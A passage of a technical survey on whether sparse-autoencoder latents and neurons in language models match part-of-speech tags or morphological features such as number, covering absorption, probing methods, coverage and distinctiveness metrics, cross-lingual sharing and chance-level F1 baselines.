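The second and third rows show the noun latent split by number, and Penn tags describe both resulting latents perfectly. The last two rows show a latent for "time" absorbing that word. The noun latent then no longer fires on that one word, and the "time" latent matches no tag at either level. Precision for NOUN is 1.00 throughout, so only recall shows the change.

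Absorption can also produce the second and third rows. If a plural latent absorbs every plural noun, the general noun latent is active only on singular nouns and matches NN perfectly, even though its direction still represents nouns in general. So a perfect match with a fine tag shows when a latent is active, but not what it contributes to the reconstructed activations.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, interpret high precision with low recall as a possible sign that a unit is more specific than the label. A latent may also show this pattern if it is general but absorption keeps it from firing in many cases.

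The dictionary's settings affect both precision and recall. In Gemma Scope, a published collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active latents per token, and the reverse in those with many. Wider and sparser dictionaries also had more absorption. A finding that latents match fine tags better than coarse ones may therefore depend on the dictionary as much as on the model.

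### Counting how many latents a category needs

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most k units. Testing every combination of k units is rarely feasible, so researchers usually rank the units first. Gurnee and colleagues list several ways to rank them, including the difference between a unit's mean activation on tokens with and without the label, its mutual information with the label, and its coefficient in a larger probe. Researchers then keep the top k units and train a new classifier on them alone. With k = 1, the method finds the unit that best predicts a label.

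Chanin and colleagues used these probes to detect splitting. They raised k one step at a time and counted a split whenever F1 rose by more than 0.03. For tokens starting with "L", F1 jumped between k = 1 and k = 2 because one latent covered the capital letter and another the lowercase one. For tokens starting with "N", F1 stayed about the same.

In the noun example, when nouns are split by number, the best single latent has an F1 of 0.81 and adding the second raises it to 1.00, which clearly counts as a split. With "time" absorbed, F1 rises only from 0.97 to 1.00, a gain of 0.027, which is just below the threshold. The method therefore detects divisions that matter for a tag set but does not flag the loss of a single word. A researcher who finds that no latent matches NOUN can use the method to check whether two or three latents together do.

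### Seventeen universal tags on Llama-3-8B

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues tested a whole coarse tag set against latents in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. They ran Llama-3-8B, released in 2024, on the GUM treebank, which has 252,284 tokens with universal tags. They encoded activations from layer 30, close to the output, with a published dictionary of 131,072 latents. When the model split a word into several tokens, they used the first.

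The 17 one-vs-rest classifiers were logistic regressions with an L1 penalty, which set most coefficients to zero. They scored well on most tags and lowest on rare or mixed ones such as X (foreign words and others that fit no other tag).

They then asked how many latents each tag needs. For a tag c, they ranked the latents with positive coefficients from largest to smallest and took the top k, written $L_c^{(k)}$. If $T_c$ is the set of tokens with the tag and $a_\ell(t)$ the activation of latent ℓ at token t, coverage is

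$$\text{Cov}_c(k)=\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t\in T_c}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,\ell\in L_c^{(k)}: a_\ell(t)>0\big]$$

Coverage is the share of the tag's tokens on which at least one of the k latents is active. The group size is the smallest k that gives 95% coverage. The table shows this size for some of the tags. The paper gives some of these sizes, and the others follow from its percentages.

| Tag | Tokens | Latents with non-zero coefficients | Latents for 95% coverage |
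|---|---|---|---|
| NOUN | 29,289 | 10,043 | 34 |
| PROPN | 10,144 | 5,252 | 60 |
| VERB | 18,642 | 7,404 | 52 |
| ADJ | 11,489 | 8,877 | 81 |
| ADP | 16,655 | 6,511 | 16 |
| SCONJ | 2,878 | 3,762 | 17 |
| DET | 14,307 | 2,647 | 11 |
| CCONJ | 5,854 | 645 | 4 |
| PUNCT | 24,563 | 2,129 | 7 |
| X | 331 | 916 | 82 |

The 17 groups together contain 498 different latents, 12% of which belong to more than one group. A classifier that used only these 498 latents tagged 89% of tokens correctly, about as many as one that used the full dictionary. With 498 other latents chosen at random, accuracy fell to 23%.

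The sizes of the groups don't simply follow how common a tag is. ADJ needs more latents than NOUN, even though it has less than half as many tokens. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the differences in size mainly to variety in word forms. A few latents, each tied to one word, can cover a class such as coordinating conjunctions even if no latent represents the whole class. In their simple test sentences, the pattern for determiners hardly varied when the determiner was always "the". They therefore warn against treating a small group as evidence of a more abstract category.

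Coverage is the recall of a group of latents, meaning the fraction of a tag's tokens on which at least one latent in the group is active. It ignores false positives, so a latent active on every token would cover any tag by itself. False positives also build up as the group grows. If each of 34 latents were independently active on 2% of the tokens outside a tag, at least one of them would be active on about half of those tokens.

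Bondielli and colleagues built test sentences such as "There is a dog" from 160 nouns and 20 verbs, and counted a tag as predicted whenever any latent in the group of latents for that tag was active. Average recall was 0.94 and average precision was 0.19. Each word has one correct tag, so these figures imply that about five groups were active at a typical word (0.94/0.19 ≈ 4.9). Some of the extra activity came from latents that respond to the first token of a sentence, whatever it is. When the sentences began with "1." instead of "I", these latents became active on the number.

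These figures describe groups of latents, and a single latent inside a group may be far more precise. In several of the probes, one latent had a much larger coefficient than the others, as for DET, CCONJ, PUNCT and, less strongly, VERB. No latent stood out for ADJ, ADV or PROPN. Large coefficients show which latents to score individually, though they don't prove that a latent matches a tag. The paper doesn't report precision and recall for single latents.

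### What distinctiveness measures

On held-out text from GUM, Bondielli and colleagues also measured how often each group was active on the tokens of every tag. Let $M_{c,c'}$ be the share of tokens with tag c on which at least one latent from the group for c′ is active. For most tags, the group's coverage of its own tokens, $M_{c,c}$, stayed at about 0.95 or higher. They then defined distinctiveness as

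$$D(c)=\frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'}M_{c,c'}}$$

The mean over the 17 tags was 0.27. If every group were equally active on every tag, it would be 1/17, or about 0.06.

They explain a distinctiveness of 1 as meaning that the latents for c are active only on c tokens. But the printed formula uses only c tokens and adds up the activity of all 17 groups on them, so a value of 1 means that no other group is active on c tokens. For example, if there were only two tags, and the noun group were active on every token and the verb group only on verbs, nouns would score 1 even though the noun group is also active on verbs.

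| | Noun group active | Verb group active | D as printed | D as explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun tokens | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Verb tokens | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The printed formula gives nouns a perfect score, although their latents are also active on every verb. The version that fits the explanation divides by $\sum_{c'}M_{c',c}$, one group's activity summed over the tokens of all tags, and gives the perfect score to verbs. Readers can't tell from the published values which version produced them, but they might be able to from the released code. The difference matters for tags such as INTJ (interjections), which has the lowest score at 0.09. That score means that interjections activate many groups if the printed formula was used, or that the interjection group is active on many kinds of word if the other version was.

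How distinct the groups are also depends on the tag set. The group for subordinating conjunctions (SCONJ) was often active on adpositions (ADP). Bondielli and colleagues attribute this partly to words such as "after" and "since", which can be either. The groups for NOUN and PROPN also overlapped. The 12-tag set of 2011 merges each of these pairs into one category. A latent that is active on both uses of "since" would produce false positives under the universal tags that separate SCONJ from ADP, but not under Penn's IN, which covers both uses.

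Merging such a pair would raise distinctiveness. By the printed formula, the activity of all groups on adpositions adds up to 0.981/0.350, or about 2.8. If 0.6 of that 2.8 came from the SCONJ group (an invented figure), merging the two groups would raise the score on adpositions from 0.35 to about 0.45. The chance level would rise only from 1/17 to 1/16.

That rise would not be evidence that the merged category is right, because merging adpositions with pronouns would often raise the distinctiveness of the remaining tags too. When two groups become one, their combined activity on any other tag's tokens can't exceed the sum of their separate activities, so no merge lowers the remaining tags' distinctiveness if the groups are otherwise unchanged. If all 17 tags became one, distinctiveness and its chance level would both be 1. A fair test would compare the merge of ADP and SCONJ with merges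 of unrelated tags, as with the clusters of word representations.

Merging can't remove every overlap. Latents for verbs were also active on nouns with the same spelling, such as "drink", and the group of latents for adjectives was often active on nouns. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that some latents respond to a word's form or position more than to its grammatical class.

They repeated parts of the study at layers 2 and 15 and found similar numbers of latents overall, 530 and 501. The number needed for individual tags changed more. For adpositions it was 71 at layer 2, 35 at layer 15 and 16 at layer 30, while for nouns it was 12, 38 and 34. Mean distinctiveness was 0.15, 0.32 and 0.27 at the same three layers. It doubled between layers 2 and 15, although the paper calls it stable, so a conclusion about how well universal tags fit at one layer may not hold at another.

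### What the universal tags leave open

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that latents and parts of speech don't match one to one. They tested only the universal tags and leave finer morphological features to future work. The 34 latents for NOUN could include one for singular nouns, one for plural nouns and 32 for particular words or topics, or all 34 could be tied to particular words. Coverage would be the same in both cases, because it measures only whether at least one latent in the group was active.

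One result hints that the latents make finer distinctions than UPOS tags do. In the sentences with "have" and "had", the number of active auxiliary latents had two separate peaks, which the paper links to the two forms. UPOS tags both as AUX in that analysis, so the tag can't explain the difference. But the contrast involves just two forms of one word and could reflect spelling as easily as tense.

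A direct test would take little new work. GUM has Penn-style tags and morphological features as well as universal tags, and Bondielli and colleagues released the activations with an index to GUM's tokens. A researcher could score each of the 498 latents against all three kinds of label without running the model again. Searching outside the 498 would also help, because the selection favoured latents that predict universal tags. The L1 penalty tends to favour one broad latent over several narrow ones that carry the same information, so a good detector of plural nouns may have been left out.

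### Latents broader than any universal tag

Some latents need a coarser label than UPOS offers. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. It merged the Brown Corpus tags into classes such as noun, verb and preposition, and used about 200,000 tokens to test how well each class predicted when a latent was active.

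Most of these classes predicted the latents poorly, but nouns and proper nouns together did better. Sun and colleagues then merged nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a single class of "meaningful words", which had an AUC of about 0.8 for many of these latents in the early layers.

This AUC treats the latent's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction. When both are yes-or-no values, it is

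$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12\big[P(\text{label}\mid\text{active})+P(\text{no label}\mid\text{inactive})\big]$$

Adding a tag to the label raises this score if and only if the latent's hit rate on that tag exceeds its average rate over the whole text. A latent whose hit rate is far above average on nouns and only slightly above average on verbs would therefore score higher with the two tags merged, much as F1 favours broad labels for weak units.

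A latent can also reach an AUC of 0.8 without covering the whole class. Nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs make up about 44% of the GUM tokens in Bondielli and colleagues' table for their classifier. In such a text, a latent active on 15% of tokens, all of them meaningful words, would score 0.83 while missing two thirds of the class. So the result supports the claim that these latents are active mostly on meaningful words, but not that they detect such words in general. Reporting recall for the merged class would show how much of it each latent covers.

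Sun and colleagues show that one latent in layer 2 is active on proper nouns and on function words such as "the" and "in". Another latent, which points in nearly the opposite direction, is active on the words that carry most of the meaning. Merging sibling tags in a grammatical hierarchy would never produce the first latent's category, because proper nouns and articles have no common parent below the level of all words.

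### Nested dictionaries and seven Penn tags

A Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls, aims to keep broad and narrow latents side by side. In an ordinary dictionary, only the full set of latents has to rebuild the model's activations. In a Matryoshka dictionary, the first few latents must also do it alone, then a larger set that includes them, and so on. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the version of the activations x rebuilt from the first m latents, training minimises

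$$\sum_{m}\beta_m\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2$$

plus an auxiliary term. Bussmann and colleagues give every level the same weight, so every $\beta_m$ is 1. The first latents have to be general because there are too few of them to cover the activations with narrow ones. A later latent can't easily take over one of their cases, since the small set still has to handle that case without it.

They trained such dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested sets, the smallest of which had 2,048. With an average of 40 latents active per token, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary. On average, one latent per letter was enough, instead of three. However, reconstruction was slightly less accurate, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

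Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has too few latents for two correlated features, a single latent mixes them, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a smaller error than reconstructing one perfectly. They call this hedging. It gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower, so the inner sets of a Matryoshka dictionary are especially prone to it. Hedging adds some of the plural direction to a noun latent, whereas absorption makes the latent less active on plural nouns than it should be.

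Because the two errors work in opposite directions, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance them by giving the inner sets less weight. They multiplied the weight by a fixed factor at each step inwards. A factor of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka dictionary, and a factor of 0 gives an ordinary one. With a factor of 0.75 and five levels, the innermost set has a weight of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32.

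They included parts of speech in their tests because they expected such general, frequent categories to appear in the innermost sets, where both errors should be worst. They chose seven Penn tags: TO ("to"), IN (prepositions and subordinating conjunctions), DT (determiners), CC (coordinating conjunctions), NNS (plural nouns), PRP (personal pronouns) and POS (the possessive ending). For each tag, they used k-sparse probing with k = 1 to find the best single latent in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained ten dictionaries for each factor.

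A factor of about 0.75 gave better results on sparse probing than either an ordinary or a standard Matryoshka dictionary. The paper plots the part-of-speech scores on their own but does not discuss them separately from the other probing tasks, and it gives no results for individual tags.

The seven tags are also a poor sample of general categories. TO covers one word, and POS covers little more than an apostrophe with or without "s". A latent tied to a single word can match TO perfectly, so a high score on that tag is not evidence about general latents. NNS, the tag for plural common nouns, covers thousands of words but is still a fine tag. If an innermost latent were active on every common noun, as the method intends, its precision for NNS would be only 0.23 in the English Web Treebank, because most common nouns are singular. The test would count that latent as a failure even though it had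 learned "noun". The set includes no verbs, adjectives or adverbs, and it never includes both a tag and the broader category that contains it.

Adding NN and the merged tag NOUN would correct part of this. If the inner sets learn broader categories, their latents should match NOUN better than NN or NNS, while latents that first appear in the outer sets should more often match the fine tags. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same useful latents in every run, so the comparison would need several training runs.

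## Morphological features as signals

A unit that is active on "books", "they" and "are" but not on "book", "she" and "is" would do badly in every test described so far, because no part-of-speech tag covers plural words in general, whereas the feature Number=Plur does. Using features instead of tags means deciding how much of a word's annotation to include in the label and which tokens to treat as negatives.

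### Three ways to build a signal

The broadest signal is 1 on any word with a given attribute-value pair, such as Number=Plur. A narrower one also requires a particular part of speech, such as common noun. The narrowest requires the whole feature bundle to match. For example, the bundle signal built from "buy" in "They buy and sell books" is 1 on other third-person plural verbs in the present tense, but 0 on "bought" and on "buy" in "we buy".

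Of the 19,940 tokens with Number=Plur in the English Web Treebank (EWT), 2,403 are main verbs. Verb bundles also record three persons and two tenses, so the plural verbs divide into six bundles, which average about 400 tokens each, or 0.16% of the treebank.

Bundles become rare much faster in richly inflected languages. Czech adjectives, for example, vary by gender, number, case and degree of comparison. The next table assumes a text with 10,000 adjectives in which every combination is equally common.

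| Features in the label | Possible bundles | Adjectives per bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (3 values) | 3 | 3,333 |
| Gender and number (2) | 6 | 1,667 |
| Gender, number and case (7) | 42 | 238 |
| Gender, number, case and degree (3) | 126 | 79 |

In real text, a few bundles would be much more common than this, and most would be rarer. Even single values can be too rare to test. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) dropped every value, including the Spanish future tense, that had fewer than 100 different words in any of their training, validation or test sets.

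A unit that responds to only one feature in a bundle also scores low on that bundle. Suppose a unit is active on all plural nouns and nothing else, in a language with seven equally common cases. For the bundle "plural and accusative", its recall is 1 but its precision is 1/7, so its F1 is 0.25. Mutual information has the opposite bias if the bundles form one multi-class label, because splitting a label into finer classes never lowers the mutual information, even for a unit that ignores case.

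### Which tokens count as the rest

In a test of a part-of-speech tag, the negatives are all the tokens with other tags, but many tokens have no value for a given morphological feature. An adverb is neither singular nor plural, so a test of Number=Plur can either count adverbs as negatives or leave them out.

The invented text of 1,000 tokens shows what difference this makes. It has 60 plural nouns, 130 singular nouns and 40 other plural words. Suppose that 70 of the remaining tokens are singular words such as "she" and "has", and that the other 700 have no Number. For a unit that is either active or inactive, AUC is the average of the share of positives on which it is active and the share of negatives on which it is inactive.

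A unit that is active on all nouns, singular or plural, and on no other tokens cannot tell plural from singular. It is active on all 60 plural nouns. If every other token counts as a negative, it is also inactive on the 810 of 940 negatives (86%) that are not nouns, so its AUC as a detector of plural nouns is 0.93. If only the 130 singular nouns count as negatives, it is active on all of them, and its AUC falls to 0.50, the level of chance.

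The table gives the AUC of four units, with the negatives after "vs".

| The unit is active on | Plural words vs all other tokens | Plural words vs singular words | Plural nouns vs all other tokens | Plural nouns vs singular nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nouns | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Plural nouns | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All plural words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Plural nouns and all tokens without Number | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

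The last row shows how leaving tokens out can mislead. That unit is active on 760 of the 1,000 tokens, most of them adverbs, prepositions and similar words, yet it gets a perfect score when the test includes only nouns. It is safest to test both on all tokens, to see where the unit is active, and within nouns, to see whether it separates plural from singular.

The noun unit's F1 for plural nouns, by contrast, is 0.48 with either set of negatives, because all its false positives are singular nouns, which both sets contain. But a unit that is active on every token would get 0.11 on the full text and 0.48 among nouns, so the noun unit beats that baseline on the full text and only matches it among nouns.

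When the negatives are limited to singular words of any part of speech, a unit that detects nouns scores much lower on a test for plurals, but it may still score above chance. In EWT, 51% of plural tokens are common nouns, compared with 42% of singular ones. A unit that is active on all common nouns and no other tokens therefore has an AUC of 0.54 for plural against singular words, down from 0.68 for plural words against all other tokens. Its AUC falls to 0.50 only when the plural and singular words are the same part of speech.

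### How many dimensions carry a feature

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues split each word's bundle of morphological features into attribute-value pairs and trained a separate probe for each attribute, so each probe distinguishes only between values of the same attribute. The tense probe, for instance, is given only words that have a tense and predicts which tense each one has. Function words and content words share the same probe, so part of speech can still have some influence on the results for attributes such as Number.

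They asked which dimensions of a representation carry an attribute, an approach they call *intrinsic probing*, rather than only whether a probe can recover the attribute from the whole representation. They used Universal Dependencies treebanks in 36 languages, with the features converted to UniMorph's scheme. They compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

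For each value v of an attribute, their probe fits a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$, to the representations of words with that value. It then applies Bayes' rule to a word's representation h, using only a chosen set of dimensions C:

$$p(v\mid h_C)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\,\mu_{v,C},\,\Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'}p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\,\mu_{v',C},\,\Sigma_{v',C})}$$

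The Gaussian makes the search practical because the researcher can test another set of dimensions by picking out the matching entries of the mean and covariance, without new training. The search starts with the dimension that best predicts the labels on validation text, then adds the one that helps most in combination with it, and continues up to 50 dimensions. A probe that had to be retrained for each set would take over 37,000 training runs for one attribute in BERT.

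On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions were enough to capture most of what the probe could find about an attribute, compared with about 10 in fastText. Two BERT dimensions largely separated the English past tense from the present. Two fastText dimensions gave on average 31% of the information needed to determine an attribute's value, about twice as much as two BERT dimensions. Both models date from before 2020.

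Because the 35 dimensions are measured jointly, there may be no single good detector of plural words among them. Only the first dimension the search picks is the best on its own.

Another weakness of the Gaussian probe is that many dimensions don't follow a Gaussian distribution. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, replaced it with a linear probe trained on many random subsets of dimensions. They compared the probes on 29 language-attribute pairs. With 500 random dimensions, the Gaussian probe's estimate of normalised mutual information averaged −414, although the true value can't be negative. Their best probe averaged 0.69. The earlier study used at most 50 selected dimensions and kept the best estimate found at each size, which limits this error.

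Their results for gender show that granularity matters even within one attribute. The probe recovered gender better, and with fewer dimensions, in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two genders, than in Russian and Polish, which have three. A third gender makes the task harder, so needing more dimensions is not evidence that the model represents gender itself differently.

### Whether the same neurons serve several languages

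A unit that tracks plural number in general might do so in more than one language. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) tested this on 43 languages and 14 attributes in multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-RoBERTa. For each attribute in each language, they found the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer, then counted how many each pair of languages shared.

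On average, two languages shared about 20% of their 50 neurons. Two random sets of 50 neurons out of 768 would share about three, or 7%. The table shows the percentage of language pairs with a statistically significant overlap, after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Attribute | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa base | XLM-RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
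| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |

Stańczak and colleagues found that the overlap between the neurons different languages use for an attribute generally fell as the attribute had more values. Number and person were exceptions, and number stood out in all three models. Case can have many values, and languages differ in which ones they use, so two probes for "case" may be distinguishing rather different sets of values. Comparing one shared value, such as the accusative, would be a fairer test of whether languages share neurons for case.

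The row for part of speech is a reason not to generalize that morphological features suit neurons better than part-of-speech tags do. In multilingual BERT, the share of pairs with a significant overlap is ten times as high for number as for part of speech, but in the large XLM-RoBERTa the two shares are almost equal.

An overlap also doesn't show that a neuron plays the same role in both languages. A neuron could activate strongly on plurals in Russian and weakly on plurals in Polish and still count as shared. Comparing its mean activation on each value of the feature in each language would be enough to check for this.

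### Number between the subject and the verb

Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported a much more concentrated case in 2019. According to the summary in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, they identified two units in an LSTM that are largely responsible for making verbs agree with their subjects in number.

Agreement connects nouns with verbs, so neither a noun tag nor a verb tag suits a unit that tracks agreement. Number=Plur may not suit such a unit either. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a network has to keep the number of "keys" available until it predicts "are". A unit that does this by staying active from "keys" to "cabinet" is active on four words, only one of which is plural, so its precision for Number=Plur is 0.25. A better hypothesis function would return 1 wherever a plural subject has appeared but its verb has not, which a researcher can work out from the syntactic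 annotation.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention and feed-forward (MLP) part of Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. They found latents of both kinds. Some latents in the first layer are active on plural nouns. Another, in the last layer, helps the model choose a plural verb and is active on "sees" in "the dogs that the woman sees". Because "sees" is singular, a test against Number=Plur would count that activation as a false positive.

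To find candidates, they compared activations on singular and plural nouns with a score called Cliff's delta:

$$\delta=P(a_{plur}>a_{sing})-P(a_{plur}<a_{sing})=2\,\text{AUC}-1$$

The AUC here measures how well a latent separates plural nouns from singular nouns. It doesn't show whether the latent is also active on "they" or "are", so the AUC alone isn't enough to determine whether "plural noun" or Number=Plur describes the latent better.

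They then replaced a latent's activation on the subject with its activation in a matching sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. Removing the plural latents made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them had the opposite but weaker effect. The latents for singular nouns had less influence than the plural ones. They got similar results on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that Pythia-70M marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default, instead of marking both. If so, a researcher looking for a unit that matches Number=Sing might find none with much effect, even though the model distinguishes singular from plural. Testing only one of the two values could lead to the wrong conclusion about the whole attribute.

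Some latents were narrower than any English morphological feature. One was active on plural nouns for humans, such as "children", and another on plural nouns for animate beings. Universal Dependencies has an Animacy feature, but in the languages Stańczak and colleagues sampled, it appeared almost only in Slavic ones. To test an English latent of this kind, a researcher would have to add a list of animate nouns to the annotation.

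Another latent shows why a latent's activity and its effect need separate tests. Setting it to a high value made plural verbs more likely in sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees". Without this intervention, though, its activity followed the grammatical number of "woman", the noun inside the relative clause, rather than that of "dogs". The intervention alone would have suggested the wrong label.

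### Latents shared across languages

In larger models, some latents for grammatical features represent the same feature in many languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, whose training text was mostly English, and of Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They took annotated sentences in those 23 languages from Universal Dependencies.

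They did not score latents word by word. For each feature in each language, they summed the layer's activations over a sentence and trained a logistic regression on the result. They then estimated how much each latent contributes to the probe's output m. If the latent's activation is $a_{clean}$ on one sentence and $a_{patch}$ on a contrasting one, the estimated effect of swapping them is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}=\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{patch}-a_{clean})$$

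This technique, attribution patching, avoids rerunning the model for every latent. To make the estimate more accurate, they took the slope at ten points between the two activations. They kept the 32 most influential latents for each probe and compared the sets across languages.

The overlap, measured as IoU, reached 50% for some features, which means that two sets of 32 latents shared about 21. Features that more languages have, such as number, tended to overlap more. One latent was among the 32 for gender in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. For most features, including past tense and accusative case, several latents were influential in nearly every language that has the feature, while many others mattered in only a few languages.

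Brinkmann and colleagues also switched off every latent that was influential in at least two languages, and the Llama probes' performance fell to 61%, close to chance. When they switched off only the most widely shared quarter of these latents, it fell to 64%. They conclude that the probes depend mainly on a small set of highly multilingual latents. The test is partly circular, because they ranked the latents by how strongly they affect the probes as well as by how many languages share them.

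Translation provides more convincing evidence. Adjusting one latent at a time while Llama-3-8B translated between English, French, German and Turkish often changed the number, tense or gender of the output, and rarely affected the other features. The strength of the adjustment had to be tuned for each feature and language.

The probes used sums over whole sentences, so the sharing results don't show which label fits a latent best. Latents active on plural nouns, on plural verbs or on the word before a plural verb could all help a probe detect a plural. The paper gives examples of latents active on plural nouns or past-tense words in several languages, but only a test on individual tokens could distinguish a latent for Number=Plur from one for "plural noun".

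Some latents may fit a combination of features. The latents for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 41%, compared with an average of 14% over all pairs of values. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many words mark both at once, like French "il" ("he"). A latent active only on masculine singular words has low recall for each feature separately and needs both in its label.

The degree of sharing also depends on the layer and perhaps on the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports 540 latents in Llama 3.2 1B that are each specific to one language, mostly in the middle and late layers. Latents shared by nine or more of the 15 languages studied were most common in the early and middle layers. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their dictionaries mainly on English text,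 so the dictionaries may have few latents for patterns found only in other languages.

### When a feature fits better than a tag

A feature can have a large advantage over tags when a unit responds across parts of speech. If a unit is active on exactly the 19,940 plural tokens in EWT, its F1 is 1.00 for Number=Plur, but only 0.33 for the best combination of universal tags (NOUN with PRON) and about 0.70 for Penn's two plural noun tags together. If a unit is active only on plural common nouns, the Penn tag NNS fits better, with an F1 of about 0.99 compared with 0.67 for Number=Plur. A high score for Number=Plur among nouns is therefore not enough reason to prefer the feature, because the unit also has to respond to plural pronouns or verbs.

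Outside English, there are often fewer alternatives to morphological features. Universal tags do not mark case, gender or tense, and the Penn tags apply only to English. To describe a unit that tracks the accusative case in Russian, for example, a researcher would have to use features or a tag set made for Russian.

In any such match, the unit may be responding to spelling. Most English plural nouns end in "-s", so a unit that detects that ending would separate plural nouns from singular ones almost perfectly. Using only singular nouns as negatives prevents a unit from scoring well just by detecting nouns, but it doesn't rule out a unit that detects the ending.

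A unit that seems to encode plural number may only be detecting the ending "-s". Verbs can help test this, because their "-s" marks the singular, as in "the dog barks" but "the dogs bark". A unit that is active on both plural nouns and plural verbs can't simply be detecting the ending. The doubt is strongest for units that are active on nouns alone, which can be tested on irregular plurals such as "children" because these lack the "-s".

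How models split text into tokens weakens the objection somewhat. Solinsky and Pakhomov note that Pythia's vocabulary has separate, unrelated entries for "go" and "goes", and that the model rarely produces "s" as a separate token. For common words, then, the model can't identify the ending from the token and has to learn which forms belong together. Rarer words break into pieces that may well share an ending, so the objection applies more strongly to them.

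A fastText vector is the same in every sentence, so any information it carries about tense or case comes from the word and its typical uses. Even so, with 50 dimensions it encoded most attributes better than BERT did, except for animacy, gender and number. A probe can evidently recover much of the annotation without analyzing the sentence, so a match between a unit and a feature is weak evidence that the unit tracks grammar in context.

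Common precautions against memorised words don't stop a probe from relying on suffixes. Stańczak and colleagues made sure that no dictionary word appeared in both training and test text, in any of its forms, but a probe trained on "books" can still recognise "cars" as plural by its last letter. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* likewise reports that memorised words don't explain how well latents predict universal tags, but this doesn't rule out reliance on suffixes that thousands of words share.

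Latents that respond to the same grammatical feature across languages are harder to explain by spelling, especially if the languages use different scripts or form their plurals differently, as Turkish does with "-lar" or "-ler". A plural latent shared by English, French and Spanish is weaker evidence of grammar, since all three commonly write plurals with "-s". Researchers still disagree about how much of the sharing comes from grammar rather than written form. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that written form matters more.

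## Chance levels, word identity and label errors at different levels of detail

A unit can match a label by chance, or because the label covers only one word, and errors in the labels can hide a real match. All three effects depend on how fine the tag set is, so the same F1 score can be strong evidence that a unit encodes one tag but little evidence for another.

### What a random unit scores

Suppose a unit is active on a random share r of all tokens, and a category has prevalence p. The unit's expected precision is p and its expected recall is r, so

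$$F1\approx\frac{2rp}{r+p}$$

| The unit is active on | p = 0.02 | p = 0.06 | p = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10% of tokens | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 50% of tokens | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| All tokens | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

In the invented text of 1,000 tokens, 6% of tokens are plural nouns and 19% are common nouns of any kind (NOUN). An F1 of 0.3 is well above chance for plural nouns, but for NOUN, a unit that is active on every token scores slightly higher than that. Correcting for chance matters most for units that are often active. For a latent active on 1% of tokens, chance F1 stays below 0.02 however broad the tag is.

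Subtracting chance also corrects the tendency of weak units to match broad labels best. Unit C's F1 rose from 0.15 on plural nouns to 0.19 on nouns and 0.20 on "noun or verb", but the chance levels are 0.075, 0.13 and 0.15. Subtracting them leaves 0.075, 0.06 and 0.05, so the unit now scores highest on plural nouns.

For a random unit, the expected correlation is 0 and the expected AUC is 0.5, however common the tag is. The true mutual information is 0, but estimates from a finite text are too high by about (k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for an on-or-off unit, k tags and N tokens. With 10,000 tokens, the excess is about 0.001 bits for 17 tags and 0.003 for 45, so the finer tag set's estimate is inflated slightly more.

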